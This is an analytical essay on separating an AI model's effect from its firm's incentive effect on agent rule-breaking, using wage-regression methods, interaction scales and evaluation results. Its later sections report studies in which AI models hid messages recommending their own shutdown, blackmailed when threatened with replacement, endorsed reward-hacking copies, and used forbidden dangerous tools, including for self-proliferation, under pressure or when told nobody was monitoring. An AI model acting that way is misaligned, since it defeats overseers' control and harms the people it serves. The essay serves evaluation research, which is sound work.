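# When an AI model's behavior depends on the firm that runs it: interaction effects and the limits of additive decompositions

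## Separating an AI model's effect from its firm's effect

An AI agent is an AI model, such as a particular version of Claude or GPT, that works through a task on its own, choosing each action after seeing the result of the last. How an agent behaves inside a firm depends partly on the AI model, which a developer trained beforehand, and partly on the incentive regime, meaning the goals, rewards, threats and oversight that the firm places around the model. Labor economists faced a similar problem with workers and employers. They used a regression that gives every worker one number and every firm another, and adds the two. Anyone trying to separate the AI model's effect on an agent's conduct from the firm's effect will probably start from that regression.

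Firms run largely by AI agents already exist. Fortune (2026) described stores and cafés that Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, operates with no human decision-makers. A lead agent acts as chief executive, and agents under it handle procurement, logistics and customers. When a café needed a barista, the lead agent posted the job, interviewed applicants by phone and made the offers.

Suppose the AI agents at a business of this kind begin quoting false delivery dates and later withhold refunds, and an auditor eventually notices. The owner can replace the AI model or change the incentives. Replacing the model wastes money if any model would cheat under the current sales targets, and changing the targets won't help if this model would cheat regardless of them. A regulator who oversees hundreds of such firms faces the same choice with more at stake.

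People who test AI agents face a milder form of this problem. A benchmark usually reports one score per agent, which combines the effects of the AI model and its scaffold, the software that feeds it instructions, gives it tools and organizes its steps. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) points out that a higher score may come from a more capable AI model, a better scaffold, or a better match between the two. The standard regression has no term for how well the two match.

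### The additive specification

Write y for the outcome, say the percentage of audited tasks in which an agent broke a rule. For AI model m at firm f, the additive specification is

$$y_{mf} = \alpha_m + \psi_f + \varepsilon_{mf}$$

where α is the model effect, ψ is the firm effect and ε is noise.

The form comes from research on wages. Some firms pay much more than others. They might pay the same person more, or they might hire people who would earn more anywhere. Abowd, Kramarz and Margolis (1999), in *High Wage Workers and High Wage Firms*, separated the two explanations using records on over a million French workers and more than five hundred thousand employers. They regressed the logarithm of pay on a person effect, a firm effect and observable characteristics of the worker. Person effects mattered more than firm effects, and explained about 90% of the pay differences between industries.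 Some of the early conclusions did not hold up. Computers then could not solve the full regression, so the three economists used an approximation, and Kline (2024), in *Firm Wage Effects*, recounts how later work traced several findings to it. The specification still became standard, and economists have since used it on patients who move between regions and on banks that lend to firms.

Additivity is a strong claim, and it is easy to read past it. It means that moving from one firm to another shifts every AI model's behavior by the same amount. Bonhomme, Lamadon and Manresa (2026), in *A Users' Guide to Uncovering Worker and Firm Effects*, illustrate it with three workers. Two of them leave a high-paying firm for a low-paying one, in different years and from different salaries, and take exactly the same percentage cut. The third goes the other way and gains exactly what the others lost. For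 AI models, an invented example with the noise removed looks like this:

| Rule-breaking, % of audited tasks | Firm 1 | Firm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI model A | 12 | 5 |
| AI model B | 9 | 2 |

The rate is 7 points lower at firm 2 than at firm 1 for both AI models. Equivalently, A is 3 points worse than B at both firms, so the double difference (the gap between the AI models at one firm minus their gap at the other) is zero. If B's rate at firm 2 were 6% instead of 2%, adding a model effect and a firm effect could not reproduce the table, and the remainder would be an interaction.

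When additivity holds, the owner can add up the savings from separate changes. Firm 1, which runs A, saves 3 points by switching to B, 7 points by becoming like firm 2, and 10 by doing both. The same estimates also predict results for pairings that nobody has seen. Bonhomme and colleagues call the equivalent task for wages a formidable extrapolation problem. In one German application that they describe, the regression predicts a wage for each of 16 million workers at every one of 1.5 million establishments, though each worker had passed through only a few. A similar table for AI models would be useful to regulators, but its predictions would be only as reliable as the additivity assumption.

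### What switches reveal

Plain averages don't separate a model's effect from its firm's. In the table above, suppose A does 90% of its work at firms like firm 2, while B does 90% of its work at firms like firm 1. A's overall rate of rule-breaking is then 5.7% and B's is 8.3%, so B looks worse even though it breaks rules less often than A at any given firm. Abowd and colleagues showed that, in general, when a regression leaves out firm effects, each person's estimated effect includes the average effect of the firms that employed that person, weighted by time spent at each. Likewise, when a regression leaves out person effects, a firm's estimated effect includes the average quality of its staff.

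Switches help separate the two effects. When an AI model moves from firm 1 to firm 2, subtracting its result at one firm from its result at the other cancels the model effect, leaving the difference between the two firm effects plus noise. When a firm replaces model A with model B and changes nothing else, the firm effect cancels, leaving the difference between the model effects. Switches reveal only differences, because adding five points to every model effect and subtracting five from every firm effect leaves each sum unchanged. Researchers therefore set one firm's effect to zero and measure the others against it.

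We can estimate the gap between two firms only if a chain of switches connects them. Two firms that have never shared an AI model are still comparable if each has shared one with the same third firm, because we can subtract one gap from the other. Economists call a group of firms linked by such chains a connected set. In the German records that Kline reviews, the largest connected set holds 97 to 98% of the observations, so little is lost by discarding the rest. Firms outside the set can't be compared with firms inside it. Abowd, Kramarz and Margolis (1994) give an example with nine workers, three of whom spend their whole careers in one type of firm that nobody else enters or leaves. The effects of those three workers can't be separated from the effects of their employers, so the economists had to set the person effects to zero by assumption. Similarly, if a firm has only ever used an AI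 model built for it alone, no regression can separate the model's effect on how often its agents cheat from the firm's effect.

Switches must also be exogenous, meaning that the noise is unrelated to which AI model runs at which firm and when. The estimates remain valid even if firms with brutal sales targets all prefer AI model A, because the regression accounts for lasting differences between firms. They are biased when a firm switches in response to a temporary disturbance. Suppose A normally breaks rules in 12% of tasks at firm 1, but a dispute with a supplier raises the rate to 20% for a quarter. The board replaces A with B, the dispute ends, and the rate drops to 9%. The switch seems to have lowered the rate by 11 percentage points, but 8 of those come from the end of the dispute and only 3 from B.

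Abowd and colleagues explicitly assumed exogenous switching and conceded that its failure was "clearly an important problem". Economists still argue about the assumption. Kline adds that the formal condition combines two assumptions, that temporary shocks do not drive the switches and that effects add up. The two are related in practice. If some pairings work better or worse than the sum of their separate effects, the difference ends up in the regression's error term. When a firm switches to an AI model because the two fit well together, its switch then depends on that error term.

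### Managers, a closer precedent

Managers are a closer analogy than wage earners to AI agents in charge of a firm, because the outcome studied is the firm's behavior rather than a person's pay. In the standard work, *Managing with Style* (2003), Bertrand and Schoar searched three decades of data on large American companies for top executives who had worked in at least two firms, for at least three years in each. The resulting sample had about 600 firms and slightly over 500 managers, 117 of whom had moved from one CEO job to another. For each corporate policy, they ran a regression with firm effects, year effects and controls such as company size, then added manager effects to see how much more of the variation it explained.

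On average, the adjusted R², the share of variation explained, corrected for the number of variables, rose by more than four percentage points. The increase varied widely. The adjusted R² went from 39 to 41% for borrowing relative to assets, from 25 to 36% for the number of acquisitions, and from 46 to 83% for overhead costs. A manager at the 75th percentile raised a firm's return on assets by about 3 percentage points, and one at the 25th percentile lowered it by about as much.

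Bertrand and Schoar then tested whether managers carry their style from one firm to the next. They measured how far each manager's first firm departed from its expected policy and used that to predict the departure at the second firm. Each extra acquisition at the first firm predicted about half an extra one at the second. As a check, they repeated the analysis using the three years before the manager arrived at the second firm, and the coefficient fell from 0.49 to −0.02. This is evidence against the idea that boards had already changed course and hired a manager to suit. But managers do not move between firms at random, so Bertrand and Schoar did not claim to have measured what managers cause.

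Later work has challenged these results. *Managers with and without Style* (Fee, Hadlock and Pierce, 2013) examined departures that the firm had not chosen. An early version, which Small (2011) introduced on a Harvard Law School forum as *Managers Who Lack Style*, used data on 8,615 listed firms and on chief executives who had died, fallen ill or, in some of the analysis, retired at the usual age. Firm policies changed no more than normal after these departures, but they changed a lot after departures that the firm had brought about. The three economists concluded that managers do not carry their styles from one employer to the next. A board that wants a new direction hires a new leader to pursue it, which makes it hard to separate the leader's effect from the effect of the new direction in a regression.

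Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting Managerial "Style"*, replicated Bertrand and Schoar and found mostly weaker manager effects, so they randomly assigned the managers to firms where they had never worked and reran the analysis. The estimated effects were about as strong as those from the managers' real careers.

That result should worry anyone who plans to fit the same regression to AI models and report that the model effects are "significant". But it doesn't show that managers never matter. *Managers and Productivity in the Public Sector* (Fenizia, 2022) used the rotation of managers across Italian government offices, together with a direct measure of output, and found that a manager one standard deviation better than average raised an office's productivity by 10%. The gain came mostly from older workers retiring when a more productive manager took over, so the manager's effect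 worked through the people already in the office.

The lesson from Fee and colleagues is probably the most useful one for AI. A firm that replaces its AI model after a scandal is likely to rewrite the model's instructions and tighten its oversight in the same month. An analyst who only compares behavior before and after the replacement will attribute the whole change to the model.

### How AI models differ from workers

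Wage data contain far more workers than firms, whereas a few AI models serve a great many firms. An AI model used at a thousand firms links all of them, so the firms are easy to compare. Comparing the AI models can be harder. If every firm uses only one AI model, the data split into separate groups, one for each model, with no firm connecting them. A single firm that has used both A and B connects two groups, but the comparison of A with B then depends entirely on what happened at that firm. Adding more firms also doesn't add more AI models. With five AI models, an analyst can estimate five model effects, perhaps very precisely, but has little basis for conclusions about AI models in general.

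An analyst can also compare an AI model's behavior across firms without waiting for it to switch, because the same version of Claude can work at two firms on the same afternoon. To compare two employers' effects on a worker, the analyst has to wait for the worker to change jobs, and by then the worker is older and the economy has changed. Lending is more like the AI case, since a firm borrows from several banks at a time and each bank lends to many firms. Bonhomme and colleagues note that this overlap lets researchers estimate bank effects and firm effects that vary from one period to the next.

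Kline describes the person effect as the part of a wage that a worker takes to the next job. An AI model's effect is portable almost literally, because both firms run the same trained system. However, a firm that trains its copy further on its own data has made a different model, and a developer may change a model without changing its name. Instructions count as part of the firm's effect. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a 2025 trial in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, a written prompt told the model that it owned the business. Another operator could have given the same model a different role.

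AI studies differ most sharply from the manager studies in letting an experimenter isolate the effect of a firm's incentives. A firm effect also includes the effects of the firm's customers, industry and tools, and data on real firms seldom allow anyone to separate these from the effect of incentives. With AI, an experimenter can change one line about bonuses or audits, hold everything else fixed, and repeat this for every model on the market, which nobody could do with five hundred executives. A staged firm may not bring out the conduct that a real one would, but the switching is exogenous because the experimenter controls it.

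Experimenters already fill in such grids, though so far mostly with scaffolds in place of firms. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) crossed AI models with scaffolds and collected 60,112 safety outcomes, but left some combinations empty. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) tested five AI models from three developers on the same questions under each of three scaffolds, covering all fifteen pairings. It measured accuracy, which is very different from misconduct. But because it tested every pairing, it could check additivity, which wage economists usually have to assume. Changing the scaffold shifted one AI model's accuracy by as much as 28 percentage points, and in every subset of the data the size of the shift depended on the AI model.

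## What an interaction is, and how it depends on the scale

The uneven effect of scaffolds on accuracy is an interaction. For two AI models and two firms, the double difference measures its size:

$$\Delta = (y_{A1} - y_{B1}) - (y_{A2} - y_{B2})$$

Here y_A1 is model A's rate of rule-breaking at Firm 1, and so on. When the model and firm effects are additive, the firm effects cancel inside each pair of brackets and the model effects cancel between the brackets, leaving only noise.

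This example uses a new pair of invented AI models. Firm 1 puts weak sales pressure on its agents, and Firm 2 puts strong sales pressure on its agents.

| Rule-breaking, % of audited tasks | Firm 1 (weak pressure) | Firm 2 (strong pressure) |
|---|---|---|
| AI model A | 10 | 20 |
| AI model B | 5 | 45 |

A's rule-breaking rate is 5 points higher than B's at Firm 1 and 25 points lower at Firm 2, so the double difference is 5 − (−25) = 30 points. Comparing firms instead of models gives the same number, because B's rate is 40 points higher at Firm 2 than at Firm 1 and A's is only 10 points higher, and 40 − 10 = 30. The ranking also reverses, so which model is safer depends on the firm. If rule-breaking is all that matters, Firm 1 should use B and Firm 2 should use A.

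### Interactions that a change of scale removes

Many interactions are less robust than this one, and some appear or disappear depending on the unit of measurement. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) give an example from driving in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*. On a 100 km trip, speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14. The two changes are equal when measured in speed but unequal when measured in time, and neither unit is wrong.

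The same is true of rates and odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1−p), so a 20% rate of rule-breaking means odds of 0.25, or one violation for every four clean tasks. The next table adds a third AI model, C.

| | Rate at Firm 1 | Rate at Firm 2 | Rise in points | Odds at Firm 1 | Odds at Firm 2 | Odds multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 20% | 10 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
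| B | 5% | 45% | 40 | 0.05 | 0.82 | 15.5 |
| C | 20% | 36% | 16 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 2.25 |

The double difference between models A and C is 6 points. But the odds rise 2.25-fold for both, which adds the same amount to each model's log-odds, so the interaction is zero on that scale. Statisticians call an interaction removable if some order-preserving change of scale makes it disappear.

An interaction can also be absent in percentage points but present in odds ratios. In the earlier additive example, one AI model had rates of 12% and 5% at the two firms and the other had 9% and 2%, so the double difference in points was zero. But the first model's odds were 2.6 times as high at the worse firm as at the other, while the second model's were 4.8 times as high. VanderWeele and Knol (2014) point out in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, an introduction for epidemiologists, that if two factors both affect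 a risk and their effects add, the same effects cannot also multiply. Readers who are told that "there is an interaction", but not on which scale, therefore learn little more than that both factors matter.

### Why crossovers survive

Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, asked what psychologists can conclude when they know only that their measure rises with the quantity they want to study. In an example about forgetting, correct answers declined faster in one condition than in another. Loftus drew four possible curves linking the quality of a memory to the chance of a correct answer. Two preserved the interaction, one removed it, and one reversed it, so that memories faded faster in the other condition. Only a crossover interaction held regardless of the curve.

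A's rate exceeds B's at Firm 1, so A's score exceeds B's there on any order-preserving scale, and the first bracket of the double difference is positive. At Firm 2 the order is reversed, so the second bracket is negative. The double difference is therefore a positive number minus a negative number, which can't be zero.

When the two models rank the same way at both firms, and the two firms rank the same way for both models, we can always build a scale that removes the interaction. Of the four rates for A and C, A's at Firm 1 is the lowest and C's at Firm 2 is the highest. We can give the three lower rates any scores that keep their order, then set the highest rate's score above them, at the value that makes the double difference zero.

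Such a scale may be absurd, though. Suppose B's rate at Firm 1 were 11% instead of 5%. B would then be worse than A at both firms, so a change of scale could remove the interaction, but the new scale would have to treat the step from 10% to 11% as equal to the step from 20% to 45%. It is hard to think of a question about misconduct where that would make sense. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of Interaction*, warn that anyone who accepts only reversals as evidence will overlook important interactions. They also advise against using a scale that nobody can interpret just to achieve additivity.

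The ranking of the firms can also reverse from one model to another, and no rescaling removes that either. Berrington de González and Cox cite a British study of hormone replacement therapy. Among women of normal weight, the risk of endometrial cancer was 1.54 times as high for those who had taken one form of the therapy as for those who had not. Among obese women, the ratio was 0.67. The equivalent for AI would be sales pressure that made one model cheat more and another cheat less.

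With three or more AI models and three or more firms, there can be an interaction that no order-preserving change of scale removes, even though no ranking reverses. The rates below are hypothetical data from Loftus, relabeled for three AI models (P, Q and R) and three firms (X, Y and Z).

| Rule-breaking, % | Firm X | Firm Y | Firm Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 35 | 55 |
| Q | 45 | 50 | 65 |
| R | 50 | 70 | 90 |

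R is the worst model at every firm and Z is the worst firm for every model, but there is no scale on which their effects add up. Suppose there were one, and let each letter stand for the effect of that model or firm on it. R's rate at Y (70%) is above Q's at Z (65%), so R + Y > Q + Z. Q's rate at X (45%) is above P's at Y (35%), so Q + X > P + Y. Adding the two inequalities and canceling Q and Y gives R + X > P + Z. But R's rate at X (50%) is below P's at Z (55%), which is a contradiction. Measurement theorists call the condition that fails here double cancellation. Checking it is useful for AI because an experimenter can test every model at every firm, then check every combination of three models and three firms.

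Average effects also depend on the scale. In *Buy three but get only two*, Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014) extended Loftus's argument to all three effects in a two-by-two design, the two average effects and the interaction. They concluded that the smallest of the three is always uninterpretable. In the A/B example, the smallest is the average gap between the models. A looks safer when we average violation rates across the two firms, at 15% against 25% for B. But B looks safer when we average the number of tasks per violation. A breaks a rule once every 10 tasks at Firm 1 and once every 5 at Firm 2, an average of 7.5, while B's figures are 20 and 2.2, an average of 11.1.

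### Floors and ceilings

Rates can't go below 0% or above 100%, and these limits alone produce interactions. An AI model that already breaks rules in 90% of tasks can get worse by at most 10 percentage points. If pressure rises until every model cheats almost every time, the gaps between their rates have to close, whatever the models are like. Wagenmakers and colleagues describe the same problem in memory research, where recall falls toward zero after a long enough delay, so early differences in recall must shrink too. That shrinkage is not evidence that the people who remembered more at first forget faster.

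Floors probably matter more for AI, because serious misconduct is often rare when incentives are mild. Suppose two AI models both have observed violation rates of 0% at Firm 1, but 20% and 45% at Firm 2. If the true rates at Firm 1 are equal, no change of scale removes this interaction, because equal rates stay equal on every scale. But the observed zeros don't establish that the true rates are equal, since an audit that finds no violations in 100 tasks is compatible with a true rate as high as about 3%. Wagenmakers and colleagues label such cases "borderline nonremovable", and warn against relying on a comparison in which one condition was too easy or too hard for a difference to show.

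Log-odds don't help when violation rates are near zero. The log-odds of a zero rate are minus infinity, and the odds at a rate of 3% are about 31 times the odds at 0.1%, yet an audit of 100 tasks can barely distinguish those two rates. An estimate of how much a model's log-odds rose from a rate near zero therefore depends heavily on violations that the audit was too small to catch.

Wagenmakers and colleagues suggest matching as one remedy. In a study of forgetting, the experimenter gives each person enough study time to reach the same score, then varies the delay. An AI experimenter could adjust how tempting each model's tasks are until both models break rules 10% of the time under weak pressure, then apply strong pressure to both. A clear gap between the models under strong pressure would remain after any rescaling. The drawback is that the two models would no longer face identical tasks.

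### Rates or log-odds

The choice of scale should depend on the decision it informs. Harm usually depends on how many violations occur, which favors comparing rates. Suppose A and C each handle 10,000 tasks a month under strong pressure, and a regulator has the staff to relieve the pressure on only one of them. If relief lowers each model's violation rate to its Firm 1 rate, it prevents 1,000 violations a month for A and 1,600 for C. The two models respond equally in log-odds, so a regulator who looked only at log-odds would have no reason to choose C.

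Measuring an interaction on the wrong scale can lead to the wrong choice. In data that VanderWeele and Knol reproduce, the risk of lung cancer was 0.11% for people with neither risk factor, 0.67% with asbestos exposure alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.5% with both. Together, the two exposures raise the risk by about 3 percentage points more than the sum of their separate effects, but their combined risk ratio is only 0.78 times the product of the separate ratios. Removing asbestos from smokers' homes first would save more lives, but someone going by the risk ratios would start with nonsmokers' homes. Epidemiologists have argued for decades about which scale to use, and Whitcomb and Naimi (2023) note that recent work favors the additive scale, partly because of its relevance to prevention.

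Rates have another advantage when every violation does the same harm, because expected harm is then proportional to the rate. When harm varies, someone has to choose how to score each incident, and whether there is an interaction can depend on that choice. *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (Roth and Sant'Anna, 2020) studies this problem for comparisons of changes over time in two groups. It shows that a double difference in averages is zero under every order-preserving scoring only if it is also zero for the share of outcomes below every threshold. For AI agents that issue wrongful charges, additivity would have to hold for the share of tasks with charges above $10, the share above $100, and so on. With yes-or-no outcomes, the condition is easy to meet because there is only one share to check. But the result applies only to how single outcomes are scored, and taking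 the log-odds of a rate afterward can still create or remove an interaction.

The case for log-odds is strongest when the question is about mechanism. Suppose each task exerts some pull toward breaking the rules, which varies from task to task, and the agent breaks them when the pull passes a threshold. If sales pressure adds a fixed amount to the pull, the rate of rule-breaking will change a lot for a model near 50% and very little for a model near 1%. The two changes will be equal in log-odds if the pull follows a logistic distribution across tasks. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, argues for odds ratios on similar grounds.

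But the logistic curve is an assumption. If the variation followed a normal curve instead, strong pressure would move C slightly further than A, and a small interaction would remain. Wagenmakers and colleagues point out more generally that finding additivity in log-odds doesn't make log-odds the true scale of the underlying process.

*Precise Answers to Vague Questions* (Rohrer and Arslan, 2021) shows how the two aims can call for different scales in a single dataset. In its simulated company, a mentoring program cut the share of remote workers who quit from 4.5% to 1.1%, and the share of on-site workers who quit from 46% to 32.1%. The effect was larger for on-site workers in percentage points but larger for remote workers in log-odds. A company that wants to keep as many staff as possible now should mentor the on-site workers. If it expects the high on-site quitting to end with the pandemic,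 the log-odds may better predict where mentoring will work later. Similarly, an owner who wants to predict how an AI model will behave at a firm with a very different baseline has to guess on which scale the effects will carry over.

If a report publishes all four rates and the number of tasks behind each, readers can compute the double difference on whichever scale they choose. An analyst can also check whether a conclusion holds on several plausible scales. The A/B interaction clearly holds on two, with the same sign on both. It is 30 points in rates and about 1.9 in log-odds.

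### Positive and negative complementarity

Economists describe the direction of an interaction in terms of complementarity. Crippa (2026), in *Complementarities in Sparse Two-Sided Interaction Models*, defines it by the cross-partial derivative of the outcome, which measures how the effect of raising one side's trait changes as the other side's trait rises. Complementarity has the same sign as this derivative, which is always zero in the additive specification.

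For rule-breaking, complementarity is positive when a high-pressure firm adds more violations to an AI model that is already more prone to them. Models A and C show this in rates, since C breaks rules more often at both firms and its rate also rises more. Positive complementarity is bad here because the outcome is a harm. Ceilings tend to make complementarity negative. For example, if pressure raises one model's violation rate from 30% to 90% and a worse model's from 60% to 95%, the worse model's rate rises less.

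The sign of an interaction depends on how the analyst orders the models, and a crossover makes that order ambiguous. The A/B interaction is positive if the analyst ranks the models by their conduct under strong pressure, where B is worse, and negative if the ranking uses their conduct under weak pressure. Tukey's product term, which multiplies the two effects, summarizes the direction for a whole grid in one number.

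### Sorting, triggered switches and noise

Sorting is a pattern in which AI models work at which firms, while an interaction is a pattern in what happens once they are there. If every high-pressure firm bought A, the data would contain more cases of A under high pressure, but A's rate in those cases would be the same. Borovičková and Shimer (2024), in *Assortative Matching and Wages*, set out to explain a labor market with strong sorting but little sign of interaction, where productive workers tend to work at productive firms even though less productive workers would gain about as much from working there. Crippa found both patterns in data on World Bank projects. Better managers tended to get the countries where projects did worse (negative sorting), and they also added more value in those countries (negative complementarity). The second finding may help explain the first, but each needed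 its own estimate.

Firms also choose their incentives, so Firm 2 may differ from Firm 1 in its customers and tools as well as its sales pressure. Assigning AI models to the two firms at random would show that the gap between A and B differs between the firms, but not that pressure is the reason, or that B would fall to 5% if Firm 2 relaxed its targets. VanderWeele and Knol compare this to a drug that works better for people with one hair color. Hair color may help a doctor decide whom to treat, but dyeing a patient's hair won't make the drug work better. To show that pressure itself interacts with the model, an experimenter has to vary the pressure.

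Switching models after bad outcomes can create an apparent interaction even when the effects are exactly additive. In the earlier case of the supplier dispute, replacing A with B seemed to cut rule-breaking by 11 points, although the true gap was 3. Suppose a second firm makes the same replacement on a schedule fixed a year ahead and measures the gap correctly. The double difference between the firms is then 8 points, all of it due to the dispute. Even without a dispute, a firm that switches after an unusually bad quarter will probably see some improvement, because such quarters tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. Keeping the old model on a random share of tasks after the switch would expose the error.

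Noise is the most common of these problems and the easiest to underestimate, because a double difference combines the sampling errors of four rates. With 100 independent tasks per pairing, the standard error of the double difference between A and C is about 8 points, so an audit of that size would usually fail to detect the true value of 6. Reducing the standard error to 2 points takes about 1,600 tasks per pairing. More tasks from the same quarter won't average out a disturbance that affects the whole firm, such as the supplier dispute, so the audit also has to cover several quarters.

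The A/B interaction is much easier to detect, because 30 points is about four standard errors at 100 tasks per pairing. The crossover is harder to detect because it depends on B being better than A at Firm 1, where the gap is only 5 points and its standard error is 3.7. About one audit in ten would find the models tied or in the wrong order at Firm 1, and would classify an unremovable interaction as borderline or removable. With 1,000 tasks per pairing, the 5-point gap is more than four standard errors.

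## Experiments that change the incentives facing an AI model

The A/B interaction in the previous section was invented. To find out whether real AI models differ as much in how they respond to incentives, an experimenter has to change many models' circumstances in the same way. Järviniemi and colleagues did this with 23 AI models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and collected 628,653 samples.

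Each sample put an AI model to work in one of 11 simulated workplaces, or environments, where it could do something the people in charge would disapprove of. In one environment, the model sorted Slack messages for a chief executive, and the violation was hiding a message that recommended discontinuing the assistant. In another, it filtered email, and the violation was marking a report of an AI-related security incident as spam. GPT-5 judged every transcript against a written description of the violation.

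The researchers varied 12 factors randomly and independently, so they could separate the effect of a threat, for example, from the effect of a goal. They call six of the factors strategic because they bear on what an AI model could gain or lose from a violation: a stated goal, a conflict between that goal and the company's plans, a threat to replace the AI model, human review of its actions, whether the violation would achieve anything, and whether anyone can read its reasoning. The other six include instructions to avoid misconduct, instructions to consult people, and the amount of irrelevant text.

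Three of the environments come from *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study by Lynch and colleagues in which AI models resorted to blackmail when threatened with replacement. *Agentic Misalignment* compared scenarios with and without a goal conflict, and with and without a threat. The newer study also found that both conditions raised the rate of violations.

### Pooled and separate fits

For AI model m in environment e, the study's logistic regression is

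$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b_{me} + c_1(F_1) + \cdots + c_{12}(F_{12})$$

where p is the probability of a violation, b is the starting level for that AI model in that environment, and each c is the amount that one factor adds to the log-odds. If a goal conflict adds 0.69, for example, it doubles the odds. A violation rate of 1% then becomes 2%, and a rate of 10% becomes 18%.

Interactions can appear only if the c terms can differ from one AI model to another. A pooled fit combines data from several AI models in one regression and uses the same c terms for all of them, so the effects are additive in log-odds. When each AI model in each environment is fitted separately, each fit has its own c terms, and interactions can appear as differences between the fits. Järviniemi and colleagues used pooled fits to measure average effects for groups of five or six AI models of similar capability. They used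 253 separate fits, one for each pairing of AI model and environment, to check how consistent the effects were.

Even the pooled fit is less restrictive than the regression that economists use for wages. It has a separate b for every pairing of model and environment, whereas the wage regression would add a model effect to an environment effect. The separate values are clearly needed to fit the data. In one environment, an AI model reviews transcripts of its own copies for reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the scoring to get a high score. Llama 3.3 70B recommended deploying the copies in 99.8% of samples despite the evidence against them, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 1.2%. In another environment, a user asks for an email opposing a large purchase of computer chips. Llama failed to send it in 0.3% of samples and Sonnet in 53%. The double difference is 151 percentage points,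 and the models' ranking reverses. But the two tasks differ in far more than their incentives, and many AI models failed the first one partly because they didn't read all the transcripts.

The additivity assumption therefore applies only to the factors, and the separate fits give it some support. When a goal instruction or a goal conflict had a significant effect in a fit, it increased violations, as expected, 92% of the time. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as a sign of a general tendency in AI models rather than a quirk of a few. Threats and statements about whether anyone could read the reasoning had less consistent effects. The effects of human review were even less consistent and less often large, so a firm may not be able to deter misconduct just by announcing that someone will check.

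But agreement in sign is much weaker than additivity. If a goal conflict doubles one AI model's odds and multiplies another's by 20, both effects are positive but the interaction is large. The 92% also leaves out every fit without a significant effect, and many of those fits could not have detected one. The study recorded no violations in 74 of the 253 pairings, and GPT-5 had none in 10 of the 11 environments. Such data provide almost no information about how an AI model's log-odds respond to an incentive. The regression's prior, an assumption about likely effect sizes made before seeing any data, is centered on zero. For an AI model that never breaks a rule, the estimate therefore stays close to zero, and a reader could mistake this for evidence that incentives don't affect that AI model.

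In a footnote, Järviniemi and colleagues describe a compromise between the two kinds of fit. Each AI model would have its own sensitivity to each factor, and its sensitivity in any one environment would vary around that value. A huge sample from a single environment would then rightly count as one data point about the AI model. They did not fit this version because precise estimates would have required many more environments than the 11 they managed to build.

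The researchers checked how well the additive form predicts behavior within a single pairing. For a few pairings, they ran the same configurations 30 times each to estimate how predictable the behavior could be in principle. After they added details specific to each environment, the regression captured roughly half of the predictable variation on average, though the estimates are rough and one exceeded 100%. Some of the rest may come from interactions between factors, such as a goal that matters only when nobody is watching. The researchers looked only briefly for a few such interactions and found none that were significant.

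### Goal conflict and irrelevant text

Goal conflict was one of the two factors that showed the clearest differences between AI models. It had much larger effects on Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 than on other models, too large to fit on the study's graph. These three models are recent and capable, so the pooled fits show more capable models responding more strongly to goal conflict.

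Most of the effect comes from the chip-purchase environment. The three Claude models almost always sent the email when there was no goal conflict, but often wrote back to the user first when there was one. In one transcript, Sonnet 4.5 had instructions to put business results ahead of abstract principles, while the user wanted to reopen a finished decision on ethical grounds. Sonnet pointed out what the company stood to lose and asked whether to go ahead. This counted as a violation because the user was busy and the decision was urgent, though a careful human assistant might well have done the same. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest the benign explanation that a sharper conflict is a good reason to ask for clarification.

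They then repeated the analysis without the four environments where it was most debatable whether the AI model had done anything wrong. The effects of goal instructions and goal conflict shrank greatly for the more capable half of the AI models and hardly changed for the rest. So there probably is an interaction between goal conflict and AI model, but much of it may reflect how an AI model handles an ambiguous request rather than how willing it is to cheat. The harm to an owner who needed the email sent is the same either way, but a clearer instruction would probably fix a misread request and might do nothing about a willingness to cheat.

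The "full" version of an environment adds irrelevant text. For example, the spam filter has 16 emails to sort instead of 8, and the security analyst has six false alarms to review instead of two. The extra text raised violations among Anthropic's AI models and lowered them among Meta's. It made almost no difference to Google's, and the results for OpenAI's were mixed. Because the effect changes direction between developers, no change of scale can remove the interaction. Irrelevant text isn't an incentive, but real firms differ in how much of it they give their agents, so it would contribute to their firm effects.

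Pooling can also hide the effect of filler. A fit that combines Anthropic's AI models with Meta's averages a positive effect with a negative one, and might show no effect. Pooling by capability makes a difference between developers look like a trend in capability, because all three Llama models are in the least capable quarter and Anthropic supplies seven of the 12 AI models in the top half. Järviniemi and colleagues concluded that the developer was the better explanation.

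### Pressure on a failing task

The UK study reports its effects by AI model only in graphs. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gives rates for 12 AI models with and without pressure, so anyone can compute the double differences. The AI models are older, but the contrasts between them are large.

Each of the benchmark's 979 scenarios gives an agent a task and two tools that could complete it, a safe one and a dangerous one. The instructions forbid using the dangerous tool and explain the harm it would do. The scenarios concern cybersecurity, biological and chemical hazards, and self-proliferation, where an AI model tries to copy itself or extend its control. The safe tool always returns an error, and the agent learns that the error isn't its fault. If the agent still doesn't use the forbidden tool, it receives up to 12 messages of rising pressure from increasingly senior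 people. The pressure takes six forms: deadlines, money, offers of power, scarce resources, threats to the agent's survival, and hints that nobody is monitoring it. The agent fails a scenario if it uses the forbidden tool at any point.

| AI model | Failures without pressure, % | Failures by full pressure, % | Rise in points | Odds multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2 | 10.5 | 8.3 | 5.2 |
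| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6 | 12.2 | 8.6 | 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7 | 77.8 | 74.1 | 91 |
| GPT-4o | 4.7 | 46.1 | 41.4 | 17 |
| o3-mini | 15.6 | 33.2 | 17.6 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1 | 79.0 | 41.9 | 6.4 |

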